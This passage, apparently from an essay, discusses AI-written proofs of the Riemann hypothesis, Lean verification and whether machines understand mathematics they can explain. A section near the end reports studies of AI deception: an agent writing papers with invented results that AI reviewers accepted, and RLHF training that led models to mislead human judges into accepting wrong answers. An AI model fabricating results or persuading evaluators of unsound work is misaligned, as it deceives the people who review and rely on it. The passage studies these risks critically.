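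Even when a system has to explain a result, the reader can tell it some of what she needs explained. Suppose that a proof has 30,000 steps and a number theorist would find 300 of them puzzling. A system with no idea which ones could explain every step, but the 300 useful explanations would be hard to find among 29,700 unnecessary ones. Or it could wait for her to ask 300 questions. This works without a model of what she knows, but it takes a lot of her time, and she may not realise that she has misunderstood a step. A good model of number theorists would let the system anticipate most of the questions.

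The writers of these explanations may also need only general knowledge of an audience, rather than a detailed model of any one person. Rubinstein's guide uses the same text for everyone. The AI models that helped him had presumably learned from textbooks and papers what mathematicians usually explain and what they leave out.

A harder problem for Thurston's view is that machines may be able to use new ideas before people understand them. Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would provide methods they could apply elsewhere. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that people who understood the proof might extend it, create new areas of mathematics and formulate the next conjectures. Nine days after the release, the company Axiom Math extended the method to another large family of functions, in a Lean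 proof that takes three published theorems as given. If machines can reuse a method this quickly, some of the benefits people expected from understanding the proof could come without it. But number theorists already knew these functions, so the extension does not show that a machine would choose a fruitful new direction on its own.

### Whether a machine understands if it can teach

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues connected understanding with explanation. Drawing on the philosopher Henk de Regt, they proposed two conditions, either of which would show that a machine had gained scientific understanding. The first is that the machine can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without calculating them exactly, and can use them in a new context. A physicist recognises such a consequence when she sees that heating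 a sealed jar will raise the pressure because the molecules will hit the walls faster. The second is that the machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

Krenn and colleagues turned the second condition into a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, using problems in various contexts. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, Krenn and colleagues would say the teacher understands the theory.

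The first condition doesn't mention people, so a machine could meet it without modelling anyone. Claude's proposal of √X lifts looks a little like this kind of understanding, since Claude identified the right scale for a construction nobody had carried out. Applying the method to new functions would be further evidence. The second condition probably requires some model of the student, unless the student can ask all the right questions.

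On the day of the announcement, Claude had not passed the teaching test with its closest collaborator, since Alpöge could not confidently explain parts of the argument. Claude may still have understood those parts. Alpöge had found the proof only days earlier, and many excellent mathematicians are poor lecturers, so teaching is a doubtful requirement for understanding. It is a much better measure of the benefit Thurston cared about, because it shows whether a person has learned something.

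### Explanations that persuade without being right

*BadScientist* (2025) provides some evidence for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that a system could use its knowledge of readers to hide a weak argument. It describes an agent that wrote machine-learning papers with invented results, using tactics such as exaggerating improvements and choosing weak comparisons. AI reviewers often recommended accepting the papers, sometimes after noting concerns about their integrity. Because the researchers told the agent to deceive and tested it on AI reviewers, the experiment does not show that an ordinary research agent would do this or that human experts would be fooled as easily.

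Training on approval can produce a similar effect without any instruction to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The training made people more likely to accept wrong answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. Short answers are much easier to judge than research papers, so the problem could be worse in research, although reviewers would have more time. In *SoundnessBench*, models rated flawed research proposals as sound, which suggests that automatic reviewers would not reliably catch the mistakes.

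Lean can rule out a false theorem, but a true theorem can still come with a bad written explanation. Torres reports on an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean proof released alongside it and found that the two did not correspond. A reader who heard that Lean had accepted the proof might reasonably think it had checked the written argument, when it had checked a different one.

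Accounts of the Riemann proof could mislead people in the same way, particularly if AI writes more pages than anyone has time to review. Rubinstein reduces the risk by saying which statements his guide does not prove. Linking each step to the Lean code also helps, because readers can confirm that the step is true. But many readers also want an explanation to say why a step works or which idea matters most, and they cannot use the code to confirm these informal remarks.

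The referee in Krenn and colleagues' test offers a partial remedy. A student persuaded only by an explanation's confidence will probably struggle with an unfamiliar problem, so developers could reward an AI teacher for what its readers can do afterwards rather than for how highly they rate the explanation. In mathematics, a reader might try to prove a variation of the theorem without the AI's help, and Lean could check the attempt. This would be much slower than collecting ratings. If each test took a number theorist a week, fifty number theorists would need a year to produce 2,600 results, very little feedback by the standards of modern AI training.
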